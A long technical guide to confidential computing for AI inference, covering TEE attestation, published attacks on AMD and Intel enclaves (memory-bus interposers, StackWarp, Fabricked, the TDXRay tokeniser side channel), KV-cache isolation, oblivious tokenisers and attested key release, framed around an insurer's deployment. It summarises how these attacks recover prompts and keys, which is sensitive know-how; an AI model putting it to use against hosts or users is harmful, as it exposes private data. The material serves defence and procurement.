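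Customers can't review every security patch before it goes live, because the old flaw would stay open during the review. A log lets them find out later what ran on a given day, but that may be too late to protect medical records, and a logged build can still have ordinary bugs. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one in Private Cloud Compute that earned its finder $150,000. It was a path traversal, in which a specially written file name makes a program access files outside its intended folder.

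Kerner reports that Cohere, too, plans to publish its code, releasing the full serving software for Model Vault so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak data. Each Model Vault deployment serves one customer, which reduces the danger of mixing customers' data. Cohere has registered its reference values with Intel's verification service, which compares them with the machine's measurements at startup. A match shows only that Cohere approved the software, so the customer still needs the published code to judge whether that approval was justified.

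Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens only at startup or for every request. Cohere says every inference returns an attestation report. If the customer gets this report only with the answer, it comes too late to stop the prompt from reaching the wrong machine.

Open code helps only as far as people review it well. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had published a review of every NEAR AI software image since July. In August its reviewers noted that SGLang's control routes had no password, and in September they noted that only the proxy shielded those routes from outside requests. The attacker used the route that could run code and the bug in the proxy, both of which the reviewers had missed.

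Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, likewise missed a flaw in Venice's encryption. The user's software sends a key with each request so that the server can use it to encrypt the answer. That key was outside the encrypted part of the request, in a header that Venice's own server rewrote. An insider at Venice could have put in a different key and read the answers. A researcher who goes by KTibow reported the flaw in November.

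Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of dstack, the framework that NEAR AI and Phala build on. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that pays outsiders to find flaws in these systems. An attacker therefore has more reason to search the open code than most honest reviewers do.

### Keeping users apart inside one server

Model servers process many users' requests together to make better use of the GPU. Software keeps track of which parts of the KV cache belong to which request, and the Cloudflare leak showed that this tracking can fail. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, caused such a mix-up on purpose. They used a known flaw in versions of vLLM before 0.8.0 to replace the function that looks up a request's cache with one that always returned the first user's cache. When "Alice" and "Bob" each sent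 a greeting that included their name at the same moment, both got an answer that began "Hello, Alice!"

In this attack, the GPU runs its usual functions on the wrong data. Because no unapproved program runs, checking the functions' hashes would not detect the attack.

GIFT takes the server program out of the part that users have to trust. In most serving software, the CPU side only decides where data should go and never needs to read it. GIFT makes use of this as follows:

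1. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's own key.
2. The server program schedules the work but handles only encrypted data.
3. A separate program, the monitor, decrypts the data, sends it to the GPU, and records which user owns each region of GPU memory.
4. For every GPU function, the monitor has a rule, worked out in advance, for how data moves from inputs to outputs. It applies the rule and detects any result that would combine two users' data.
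5. The monitor encrypts each answer with its owner's key before the server program gets it back.

In the attack on Bob, the server program would still request Alice's cache. The monitor's records would show that Bob's answer was about to use memory that belonged to Alice.

The monitor has 5,600 lines of code. vLLM has about 146,000 lines and 31 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, and it depends on PyTorch, which has 2.4 million lines. The monitor is much easier to review because it is small, but a serious bug in it could expose everyone's data.

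Shi and colleagues measured at most 5% less throughput for GIFT's basic version, which trusts the operator, and found no noticeable delay. A version for confidential hardware lost up to 7%, or up to 10.7% with speculative decoding. These losses include the overhead of confidential mode itself, which varied far more between the benchmarks on newer GPUs, so a company can't simply add them to its own figures or subtract them. GIFT doesn't cover side channels or the correctness of answers, so a provider could still run the wrong model.

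GIFT separates data by user, but all of the insurer's claims come from one agent. To keep one patient's details out of another patient's answer, the insurer would have to treat each claim as a separate user with its own key.

### Proving what the software cannot do

A reviewer can read code and find no leak, but that doesn't show that none exists. A formal proof can show that a program never breaks a stated rule, in any run that the proof's assumptions cover. Kang presents two designs under the name Confine:

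| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A service designed for verification | llama2.c, an existing program, unmodified |
| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | Any weights in the Llama-2-7B layout |
| What the proof shows | A successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns over the requesting client's encrypted channel | The program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private pipe |

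The client then uses attestation to check that the server is running the proved program.

Verity's rule about the current request covers a fault that ordinary memory checks can miss. If a server reuses part of its KV cache without clearing it, it could read entries left over from Alice's medical question while answering Bob, even though every read is from a valid address. The Verity proof rules this out for successful answers.

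Bastion's proof covers only where the program can write. It doesn't show that the answer is correct, and the program that reads the other end of the pipe must still handle the answer safely.

Both designs cover small models. Qwen3-0.6B has 0.6 billion parameters and Llama-2-7B about 7 billion, while one model in the 2026 benchmarks had 397 billion. Neither proof covers vLLM or SGLang, which most of those benchmarks used. An insurer that needs a large model to read medical documents currently has more reason to follow the field than to buy Confine.

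Updates also cause problems, because even a small patch changes the measurement and may break the proof. *Trust and Verify* (Birgersson, Artho and Balliu) proposes checking the program's behaviour against a formal specification, so that users don't have to inspect the code again after every upgrade. Someone still has to write a specification that covers every leak the customer cares about.

### Questions to put to a provider

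The insurer rents machines and builds its own disk image, so its engineers have to answer most of these questions themselves. They find that the server in the approved image writes the full prompt to an error log whenever a request fails, and that the log is on a disk the operator can read. They remove the prompts from the log, make the startup code check the hashes of both sets of weights, and block outgoing connections that the server doesn't need. They also make the agent reject any answer whose claim number differs from the one it sent, which will catch some mix-ups between patients but not all. The changes give the image a new measurement, which a colleague has to approve before either server can use the image.

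A company that buys a finished service should ask its provider:

| Question | Failure behind it | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which settings, scripts and files can you change without changing the measurement? | The WhatsApp audit | A complete list, with the check that covers each item |
| Would your evidence reveal a development or bypass mode, and does the client refuse it? | Phala, November | A demonstration in which the client refuses a test machine |
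| How can I tell which weights and generation settings produced an answer? | The audit of six systems | Hashes and settings that the evidence covers |
| Where does my encryption end, and which outside systems can reach that machine? | Phala's dashboard and NEAR AI's proxy | A diagram that includes monitoring, gateways and administrators' access |
| Who can restart my machine with a new script, and does it get its secrets back without a new check? | Phala, June | A rule that withholds secrets until the new measurement has passed |
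| Can I rebuild your software and get the same measurement? | The Venice gateway | Source code, fixed versions and build instructions |
| Who can replace the key that encrypts my answers? | Venice's rewritten header | Protection that lets the server detect any replacement |
| What keeps another user's cached data out of my answer? | The "Hello, Alice!" attack and Cloudflare's leak | A dedicated server, or separation that someone has tested with a deliberately altered server program |
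| Who has audited the code, what did they leave out, and do you pay for reported flaws? | The missed warnings at NEAR AI | A published audit with its scope, and a reward programme that covers the TEE software |

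## Attacks on the hardware and how to respond

Attackers got into Phala and NEAR AI through software, while the processors worked as designed. Academic researchers have also broken the processors' own protections. Some of their attacks need someone at the machine with tools, while others need only the operator's usual control of the hypervisor or firmware.

### Attacks that need physical access

Anyone who taps the connection between a TEE's processor and its memory sees only encrypted values. But server processors use deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. If a program writes only "yes" or "no" to one address, only two encrypted values appear there, and an attacker who learns which answer one of them represents can read all the others. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel's older TEE for PCs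 avoided this weakness but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while Intel wanted to reach 1 TB.

Attackers can tap the connection between the processor and a memory module with a small circuit board called an interposer. The Hacker News (2025) describes Battering RAM, a $50 interposer for the older DDR4 memory. It behaves normally at first but can later redirect protected addresses, letting the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. It breaks AMD SEV-SNP and Intel SGX, an earlier TEE that protects single programs. WireTap also targets SGX, but its interposer only reads memory traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both attacks as specific to third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4.

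TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated the cost at around $170,000. They recovered an Intel attestation key by watching a processor sign a single piece of evidence. The machine had "UpToDate" status, so Intel's checks treated it as fully trusted.

With that key, an attacker can sign evidence for software that runs outside any TEE. The team passed NVIDIA's attestation for an unprotected workload by relaying a genuine GPU report from another computer as its own. It also extracted a signing key from a confidential VM on an AMD Zen 5 processor, even though AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

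A stolen attestation key works on any computer. An attacker could take one from a machine at home and use it to imitate a server in a well-guarded data centre. Checking the name in the server's certificate makes this harder, unless the attacker can also use the forged evidence to obtain the certificate's private key.

Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and Intel takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

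Chip makers sometimes release fixes for attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers a physical attack that could let an attacker run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD released fixes for it as an extra layer of defence.

### Attacks on AMD from the host software

The security processor is a small, separate processor that sets up SEV-SNP when the machine starts and enforces its rules. It reaches main memory through connections inside the chip, which the operator's software partly configures. Three attacks from researchers at ETH Zurich exploit this control.

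In the Fabricked attack, malicious motherboard firmware misdirects the security processor's writes. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows that the table controlling access to each page of memory is then never filled in correctly. The machine still reports a successful start, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

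In BreakFAST, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), the hypervisor tricks the security processor into changing settings that the hypervisor is not allowed to change directly. In Staleus, by Schlüter and Shinde (2026), the hypervisor makes the security processor use outdated memory contents. With any of the three attacks, the hypervisor can turn on debug mode in a customer's running VM.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the German research centre CISPA, describes an attack that exploits simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one processor core run two threads at once. The team found a hidden setting that lets the hypervisor, on one thread, shift the stack pointer of a VM on the other. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps temporary values and the place it should return to after each function, so shifting it can make the program skip a check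 or use the wrong value. The team bypassed a password login, gained administrator rights in two ways, and recovered an RSA private key from one faulty signature.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | AMD server processors | What the attacker gains | Success | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with SMT on | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Control over what the program does, and through it keys and logins | Deterministic | Microcode, July 2025 |
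| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Confirmed on Zen 5; fixes for Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Full access to the VM's memory; forged evidence | 100% | Firmware, November to December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Debug access to the VM; forged evidence | 100% | AMD bulletin, May 2026 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Full access to the VM's memory | 100% | Firmware, November to December 2025 |

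AMD's severity scores are a poor guide to what a customer could lose. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates StackWarp at 3.2 or 4.6 out of 10, depending on the version of the scale. *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), also from AMD, rates Fabricked at 5.9, and AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates Staleus at 4.0. All three ratings count a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers recovered a private key with StackWarp and could read the VM's memory with the other two. The scores are also lower because the attacker needs high privileges, which confidential computing customers already assume the operator has.

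AMD and the researchers also disagree about how hard Staleus is to carry out. AMD says it depends on a race condition that requires precise timing, while Schlüter and Shinde report that it always succeeds and needs no special code in the victim's VM.

Intel's processors may have similar flaws. Schlüter and colleagues considered testing them but studied AMD's instead, because Intel's checks on these internal connections are proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a published Intel equivalent is therefore little evidence about which product is safer.

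### How TDXRay recovers prompts on Intel

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) recovered users' prompts from confidential VMs under Intel TDX without decrypting any memory. The attack used side channels, indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as which parts of memory it uses.

The leak comes from the tokeniser, the program that splits a prompt into tokens and turns each into a number. It normally runs on the CPU, before the GPU receives anything. It looks up each piece of text in a large table, where the entry for "heart" is at a different address from the entry for "lung".

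TDX encrypts the table and the prompt but doesn't hide which addresses the VM uses. Intel lets the host temporarily block pages of a VM's memory, for example to move the VM to another machine. When the VM tries to use a blocked page, an attacker who controls the host can see which page it was. The attacker can then narrow the location to 64 bytes by checking the cache the host and VM share. Most models use a public vocabulary, so the attacker can turn the sequence of locations back into text.

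The attacker must first locate the table's entries in memory. For Llama 3.2, this took about six hours and thousands of the attacker's own prompts. These locations stay valid until the model server's process restarts.

In the main test, the team used 500 one-sentence questions from a public dataset and had the server process each only once. They scored each recovered prompt by counting the single-character changes needed to correct it, dividing by the length of the original or recovered prompt, whichever was longer, and subtracting the result from 1. A 60-character question with five wrong characters would score about 92%. In a second test, they used 500 invented customer profiles and counted only exact matches.

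| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Users would hardly notice the attack, since tokenising a question took 62 milliseconds on average with Llama and 346 with Gemma while the host was monitoring it.

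These tests ran the model on the CPU, but Hornetz and colleagues argue that the attack would work just as well with the model on a protected GPU, because tokenisation would still happen on the CPU. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights. The insurer keeps its extra weights secret, but its prompts are still exposed because its open-weight model uses a public vocabulary.

The signals appeared on all three generations of Xeon processors the team tested. But the prompt-recovery tests used the serving program llama.cpp on one generation, in a small VM with one virtual processor. A busy server that tokenises many documents at once might be harder to follow.

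Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) calls the method "architecturally permitted observation" of shared hardware and says that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) considers these techniques known, documented and outside the SEV-SNP threat model. AMD found no new vulnerability in its products, but Hornetz and colleagues note that a hypervisor on AMD systems can also observe which pages a VM uses, so switching from Intel to AMD would not reliably solve the problem.

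### The cost of hiding the tokeniser's lookups

Intel's advice amounts to writing software whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. For a tokeniser, this means making every lookup appear the same to the host. Oblivious RAM is a family of methods that do this.

One such method stores the table in a secret random order and reads each position at most once. It keeps recently used entries in a separate store, which it scans in full on every lookup. If the entry it needs is already there, it reads a dummy position in the table, so the host can't tell a repeated word from a new one. After a fixed number of lookups, it has to reshuffle the whole table, which is slow.

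*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that a tokeniser's tables never change while the model is running. It keeps many copies of the table, each in a different order, so it can reshuffle some while others serve lookups. With Llama 3.1, each copy serves 16,000 lookups before it needs reshuffling, and a word needs about 17.7 lookups. A prompt of 100,000 words therefore needs 1.77 million lookups, or 111 copies without reshuffling. OTRO reduces this to 29 by splitting the prompt into chunks. While the GPU processes one chunk, the CPU tokenises the next and OTRO reshuffles the used-up copies.

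Lee and colleagues measured these costs with an NVIDIA H100:

| Method | Cost compared with an ordinary tokeniser |
|---|---|
| Tokenise on the GPU | Tokenising takes 632 times as long |
| Standard tree-based oblivious RAM | Tokenising takes 19.3 times as long; the first token takes 3.1 times as long on average |
| OTRO, prompts of 2,000 words | The first token takes 1.8–2.1 times as long on three of the four models |
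| OTRO, prompts of 100,000 words | The first token arrives 2–4% sooner on the same three models |
| OTRO with Gemma 3 4B, prompts over 16,000 words | The first token takes 1.4–1.9 times as long |

Hornetz and colleagues had measured a much higher overhead of 52 to 369 times, but for single lookups, not for the whole tokeniser.

OTRO is fast on long prompts because its work overlaps with the GPU's. Without the overlap, it delayed the first token by 24–71% at 100,000 words. An ordinary tokeniser could presumably use the same overlap, so the 2–4% gain doesn't show that hiding the lookups adds no overhead. Gemma 3 4B stays slow because its GPU work finishes before the reshuffling does. In a test of Llama 3.1 under realistic load, throughput stayed within 2% of normal. OTRO's table copies also use 1.2–2.4 GB of memory.

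OTRO still reveals how long a prompt is. In a test with 20,000 known prompts, length alone narrowed each prompt to about 46 candidates on average. Real attackers rarely have such a list, but an operator who already held copies of some medical documents might recognise one by its length. Padding prompts to a few standard lengths would reduce this risk.

### What chip makers exclude and what buyers hear

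Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks and many side channels from their security guarantees, but buyers often hear only that the operator cannot see their data. This claim appears in the headline of the article about Cohere's Model Vault. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, also writes that a TEE can keep the cloud provider from seeing the computation, but he immediately adds that these systems have vulnerabilities.

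Chip makers have good reasons for the exclusions. Stronger memory encryption once limited how much memory a TEE could protect, and large data centres have guards, cameras and records of who opens a machine. Programs that share a processor will always affect one another to some degree, and software developers know better than a chip maker which data is secret. AMD also accepted the three ETH Zurich attacks as real flaws and issued advisories for them.

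However, the exclusions leave large gaps for a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator owns the building and employs the people who open the machines. Chuang and colleagues found services that let anyone join with their own machine, even though the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can carry out TDXRay remotely, without physical access. Intel leaves the defence against it to the customer, who usually runs a tokeniser that somebody else wrote.

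It would be more accurate to promise that a TEE stops an administrator from simply copying a VM's memory, as long as the firmware is current and nobody tampers with the machine. This is a large improvement over an ordinary VM, but it doesn't justify telling customers that the operator can learn nothing.

### Responding to a disclosure

A company should keep a list of the processor models, firmware versions and GPU types that each workload runs on, and follow the advisories for them. It should read every advisory that affects its TEEs, because severity scores can be misleading.

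Fixes often exist before an attack becomes public. AMD released microcode against StackWarp in July 2025, six months before the attack's disclosure, and firmware against Fabricked at least four months before its disclosure. A customer is protected only once the cloud provider has installed the fix, and some fixes reach the provider through the server manufacturer.

**Set a minimum firmware level.** The verifier should refuse machines without the fix. AMD publishes the lowest version numbers to accept in attestation evidence, written in hexadecimal:

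| Processor series | Against Fabricked: SNP firmware | Against StackWarp: microcode |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 1D, plus a flag that confirms the fix | DE or 47, depending on the model |
| EPYC 9004 | 1C | 56, 51 or 1B, depending on the model |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 | 51 or 4E, depending on the model |

A single minimum microcode version may not work for a whole processor series. The standard EPYC 7003 needs microcode DE, while the large-cache version needs only 47. Requiring DE for both would make the verifier reject patched large-cache machines, and requiring 47 would make it accept some unpatched standard ones. The company should also raise its minimums when a newer advisory requires it, such as the BreakFAST bulletin from AMD (2026).

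A minimum version doesn't help against TEE.fail, which worked on fully trusted machines.

**Some risky features can be disabled.** Zhang and colleagues recommend turning off SMT until a machine has the StackWarp fix, though this reduces the number of threads it can run. Live migration, which moves a running VM between machines, is also worth reconsidering. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports that TDX version 1.5, which added this and other features, has 34,862 more lines of firmware code than version 1.0. However, Hornetz and colleagues found no way to turn off the page-blocking function that TDXRay uses, even for VMs that never move.

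**The contract should require physical controls.** It should say who may open a machine, who supervises them, and how the provider records each opening. Accepting only known processors or data centres also helps, as it does against diversion attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects are introducing such checks in response to TEE.fail.

If an attacker could have read a machine's memory, the company should replace every key and password the machine held. Before doing so, it should install the fix and verify the machine's new attestation evidence, since the new keys and passwords could otherwise leak in the same way.

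**Decide whether to stop.** This depends on who can carry out the attack and what they would gain:

| Situation | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| The evidence shows that the machine has the fix | Continue, after replacing any keys that may have leaked |
| A fix exists, but the provider hasn't installed it | Stop sending data to that machine and use a patched one |
| There is no fix, and the attack needs physical access | Continue only if the operator's physical controls are good enough for this data |
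| There is no fix, and the attack needs only host software | Change the workload to leak less; stop if what still leaks is too sensitive |
| An attacker can forge the evidence | Stop relying on attestation alone; continue only with separate proof of where the machine is and who controls it |

TDXRay belongs in the fourth row for the insurer because the insurer's model servers use Intel TDX, no firmware update removes the leak, and the attacker would be the cloud operator, the main adversary on the insurer's list.

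The insurer decides to install an oblivious tokeniser. In the tests of OTRO, the first token took about 0.26 seconds for a prompt of 2,000 words, so even doubling that time would add little to the 34 seconds or so of model time that a claim uses. The engineers expect to need three weeks to adapt the research code to their model, test it and approve a new disk image.

Until then, claims handlers process psychiatric and HIV-related claims by hand. The other claims continue under two temporary measures. The model servers accept connections only from the agent, so an attacker can't easily send the thousands of prompts needed to locate the table, though they could still submit text in a claim. The servers also take turns restarting every two hours, after which any locations an attacker has found are no longer useful. Hornetz and colleagues describe faster ways to find the table than their six-hour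 method, so the insurer uses the restarts only to limit the risk for three weeks.

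## Releasing keys only to verified machines

The insurer encrypts its extra weights because the cloud operator can copy the disk that stores them. A model server needs the decryption key each time it starts, and should get it only after proving what it runs. A key broker is a service that enforces this rule by releasing the key only to a machine whose evidence meets a policy.

### Two layers of keys

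Companies usually protect large files with envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The wrapping key stays in a key service or a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request, normally without releasing them.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes how to encrypt a file using its Key Management Service (KMS). The customer creates a wrapping key in KMS and requests a new data key. KMS returns two copies of the data key, one readable and one encrypted with the wrapping key. The customer encrypts the file with the readable key, then stores the encrypted file and the encrypted data key together. The customer should then delete the readable key.

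Someone who steals the disk gets the encrypted file and the encrypted data key, but can't decrypt either without the wrapping key. Using two layers also means the HSM only has to process the data key, which is usually 32 bytes long, rather than a large model's weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

### An attested release, step by step

1. The confidential VM starts and creates a temporary key pair. The private key stays in its protected memory.
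2. The broker sends a nonce. The VM requests evidence with a hash of the nonce and the temporary public key in the report data.
3. The VM sends the broker its evidence, the public key and the encrypted data key.
4. The broker has a verifier check the evidence, then compares the result with the policy for the wrapping key.
5. If everything matches, the HSM decrypts the data key. The broker encrypts it again with the VM's public key and returns it.
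6. The VM decrypts the data key and uses it to decrypt the weights in memory.

If the evidence doesn't cover the public key, the cloud operator can get the data key with a relay attack. The operator passes the broker's nonce to the real model server, then sends the server's evidence to the broker with its own public key. The broker encrypts the data key to the operator's key and logs the release as normal.

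Microsoft's Azure walkthrough uses a signed token from Microsoft's attestation service instead of raw evidence. The token contains the VM's temporary public key and lasts eight hours. Someone who copied the token could present it again, but couldn't decrypt the reply.

The sample program in Google Cloud's *Create your first Confidential Space environment* exchanges its attestation token for an access credential. The key service then returns decrypted data without encrypting it to a key held in the VM. Someone who stole a copy of the token could probably use it from another machine until it expired. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* lists short lifetimes and limited scope among the defences against this.

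### Four designs compared

Trustee is the open-source key broker of the Confidential Containers project. The other three designs come from cloud providers.

| Design | Who checks the evidence | What the machine receives | Who holds the keys | Who can change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure secure key release | Microsoft's attestation service | The HSM key itself, encrypted to the machine | Microsoft controls the root of trust in Key Vault Premium, the customer in Managed HSM | The customer's key administrators, unless they have locked the policy |
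| AWS KMS with Nitro | KMS | A data key or other result, encrypted to the machine | AWS's key service | The customer's key administrators; by default, account administrators can also grant access |
| Google Confidential Space | Google's or Intel's attestation service | Decrypted data, in Google's sample | Each data owner, in its own Google project or elsewhere | Each data owner, for its own key |
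| Trustee | The broker's own attestation service, sometimes with NVIDIA's for the GPU | A stored secret, over a channel tied to fresh evidence | Whoever runs the broker, in local storage or an outside HSM | Whoever holds the broker's administrator key |

Azure can release a wrapping key to a VM, while AWS keeps the wrapping key and returns one result per request. Azure's Managed HSM exports only keys created with a release policy. Once the VM has the wrapping key, it can decrypt every data key under it without another request. On AWS, the customer's log records the measurement with each request from an enclave, a TEE that runs beside an ordinary VM, according to AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*. A company using AWS can therefore see more of what a compromised machine does, while an Azure VM that already has its key depends less on the key service staying available.

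AWS also extended attestation to whole virtual machines in September 2025. AWS (2025) presents this as a way to verify that a company's own administrators and users have no access to a machine. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, AWS's hypervisor signs the evidence, and the two registers for AWS's early boot code contain constant values so that AWS can update that code. This suits a company that trusts AWS but worries about its own staff. The insurer's main adversary is the cloud operator, so it needs evidence signed by the chip makers. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists machines with B200 and B300 GPUs, but none of the registers AWS describes is for the GPU's own attestation report.

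Google likewise excludes attacks on Google Cloud itself from its threat model. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* describes two ways for customers to rely less on Google. They can use Intel's verifier for machines with Intel TDX, and they can keep the protected resources outside Google Cloud. NCC Group (2025) tested attestation with both Google's and Intel's verifiers when it audited Confidential Space.

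Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Azure Key Vault accepts outside verifiers. *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* allows tokens from any attestation service that meets its format rules, while *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* allows only tokens from Microsoft's own service. A buyer who wants an independent verifier should test whether Key Vault accepts its tokens before relying on it.

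A company can run Trustee on its own hardware. Confidential Containers advises running it in a trusted environment, because whoever controls the machine it runs on can take the secrets. Schambach and colleagues put their key service in its own TEE, so users can check its evidence before they give it any keys. NVIDIA's *Attestation* warns that the installation file for Trustee version 0.21.0 downloads the newest program images, so the company may get a different version from the one it reviewed. NVIDIA lists the exact hashes to use instead.

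### Who can change the policy

Anyone who can edit a release policy can add the measurement of their own program, run that program in a genuine TEE and collect the key. The list of editors therefore needs as much protection as the key.

On AWS, this list can be longer than it looks. AWS warns that its default key policy gives the account that owns a key full access, including decryption, and lets the account's general permission system grant access to others. If a company lets that system control access to the key, anyone who administers permissions can bypass the attestation condition, according to Anjuna's *Updating the KMS Policy to Authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*.

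In Azure's Managed HSM, customers decide who can use keys and change policies. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* says that technical controls stop Azure's staff from overriding those decisions. Customers can also make a key's release policy immutable, an option described in Microsoft's *az keyvault key*. This stops anyone from loosening the policy, but it also prevents customers from adding new software versions to it, so each update may need a new key.

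In Trustee, the attestation policy defines acceptable evidence and the resource policy determines which workload gets which secret, according to Confidential Containers' *Policies*. Confidential Containers' *Reference Values* notes that a party other than the broker's administrator can supply the reference values. This lets a company have one team approve software and another run the broker. But the administrator can still replace both policies, so the separation works only if somebody else reviews those changes.

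### Restarts, replicas and updates

A restart wipes the VM's memory, including its temporary private key, so every start requires a new key release. Replicas run the same image and have the same measurement, so one policy entry covers all of them.

The machine must start in the same state each time. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a saved change to the software alters the measurement after a restart, and KMS then refuses the machine's request. AWS recommends a read-only system disk, with changes kept in memory until the next restart. Data that must survive a restart can go on a separate encrypted disk.

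Kubernetes causes a different problem because one confidential VM may run several programs that start after the measurement. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that two such programs share the same attestation, so a policy based on the VM alone would let either one fetch the other's secrets. The broker needs separate proof of which program sent the request.

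An update changes the measurement on purpose. A company can handle this in two ways:

- **List exact measurements.** Somebody has to edit the policy for every update, but can withdraw one version by deleting one line.
- **Accept any image signed with the company's key.** The policy stays the same through updates, but old images still pass. AWS notes that blocking them requires a new certificate, a policy change and updated images.

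The operator chooses which disk image a machine starts from, so it could choose an old one. The insurer's earlier images, 9f3c… and 41d7…, wrote failed prompts to a log that the operator could read. If the policy still accepted 9f3c…, the operator could start that image, get the key with genuine evidence, and read any prompts that failed. The insurer therefore lists the exact measurements its policy accepts, and has removed these two from the list.

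### Two owners who distrust each other

Sometimes one company owns the weights and another owns the data. Confidential AI describes a company that has spent millions of dollars training a model and wants to license it to a customer without letting the customer copy it. The model's owner encrypts the weights before shipping them and controls the policy for releasing the key. The customer stores the encrypted file on its own systems, but only the approved serving program, with the approved settings, can get the key. The customer can still learn about the model from its answers.

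If the data is also secret, each owner needs its own key and policy. In Google's example, Alex and Bola want to find out who earns more without revealing their salaries. Each encrypts their salary with their own key and allows only a program with a particular hash to decrypt it. The program can run only if both have approved it.

Google tells both parties to read the code first, and a mistake in its own sample shows why. The program checks whether Alex earns more, then repeats that check in a different form instead of checking whether Bola earns more. If Bola did earn more, the program would wrongly report that they earn the same, even though attestation would pass and neither salary would leak.

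The arrangement also lets either owner block an update, including an urgent security fix, so the contract should set how quickly each must review a new version. One owner could submit data designed to make the program reveal the other's data. Google leaves it to the program's author to defend against this. For data with several owners, Google also describes splitting one private key into shares that only an authorised program in a confidential VM can combine.

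### Rotation, backup and outages

Replacing a wrapping key is quick, because the company only has to decrypt each data key and encrypt it again with the new wrapping key, leaving the large files unchanged. This doesn't help if a data key has leaked, because anyone who has it can still open the file. The company must then encrypt the file again with a new data key and delete the old encrypted copies. Anyone who has already copied both the file and its key can still read that version.

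Losing the wrapping key makes every file it protects unreadable, even if the files are backed up. Azure's Managed HSM protects its keys with a security domain, a set of secrets that only the customer holds. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* says that Microsoft can't recover the HSM without the security domain. Microsoft recommends splitting control across at least three key pairs, so that no single person can restore the HSM. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* covers recovery even after every HSM in a group is destroyed. A company should practise this recovery, since it may otherwise not discover that key pairs are lost until it needs them.

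During a broker outage, servers that already have their keys keep running, but a server that restarts can't get its key back. Running several copies of the broker helps, and Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* gives an example with three. However, Red Hat's version of Trustee sends GPU evidence to an online NVIDIA service by default, so if the policy requires a valid GPU report, an outage at NVIDIA could stop key releases even while all three copies are working.

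The insurer is particularly exposed to broker outages because its model servers restart every two hours to limit the TDXRay attack. It changes the restart script to request a test key release first and to postpone the restart if the broker doesn't respond.

### The insurer's policy and an upgrade

The insurer runs two copies of its broker next to its verifiers, on its own hardware. They use an HSM there, with a second HSM at another site. The current server image has the measurement c07a…. After three weeks, the engineers have finished the image with the oblivious tokeniser, which measures e58b…. The release policy for the upgrade reads:

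```
RELEASE the data key for the claims weights IF
    the nonce is ours, unused and under 60 seconds old
    AND the evidence covers the temporary public key
    AND the Intel and NVIDIA certificates are valid and not revoked
    AND debug mode is off and the GPU is in confidential mode
    AND the VM's evidence contains the hash of the GPU report
    AND the firmware is at or above our minimum versions
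    AND EITHER the measurement is c07a…, until Wednesday 18:00
        OR     the measurement is e58b…, from Monday 08:00
OTHERWISE
    refuse, log the condition that failed and alert an engineer

CHANGE this policy ONLY IF
    an engineer and a security officer have both signed the change
```

The broker uses its own clock for the time limits, because the operator might be able to change the clock of a rented machine. Its log for the week includes these entries:

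| Time | Machine | Measurement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:15 | Second server, with the new image | e58b… | Release |
| Monday 10:00 | First server, routine restart | c07a… | Release |
| Tuesday 08:15 | First server, with the new image | e58b… | Release |
| Wednesday 18:05 | Test machine, with the old image | c07a… | Refuse: version expired |

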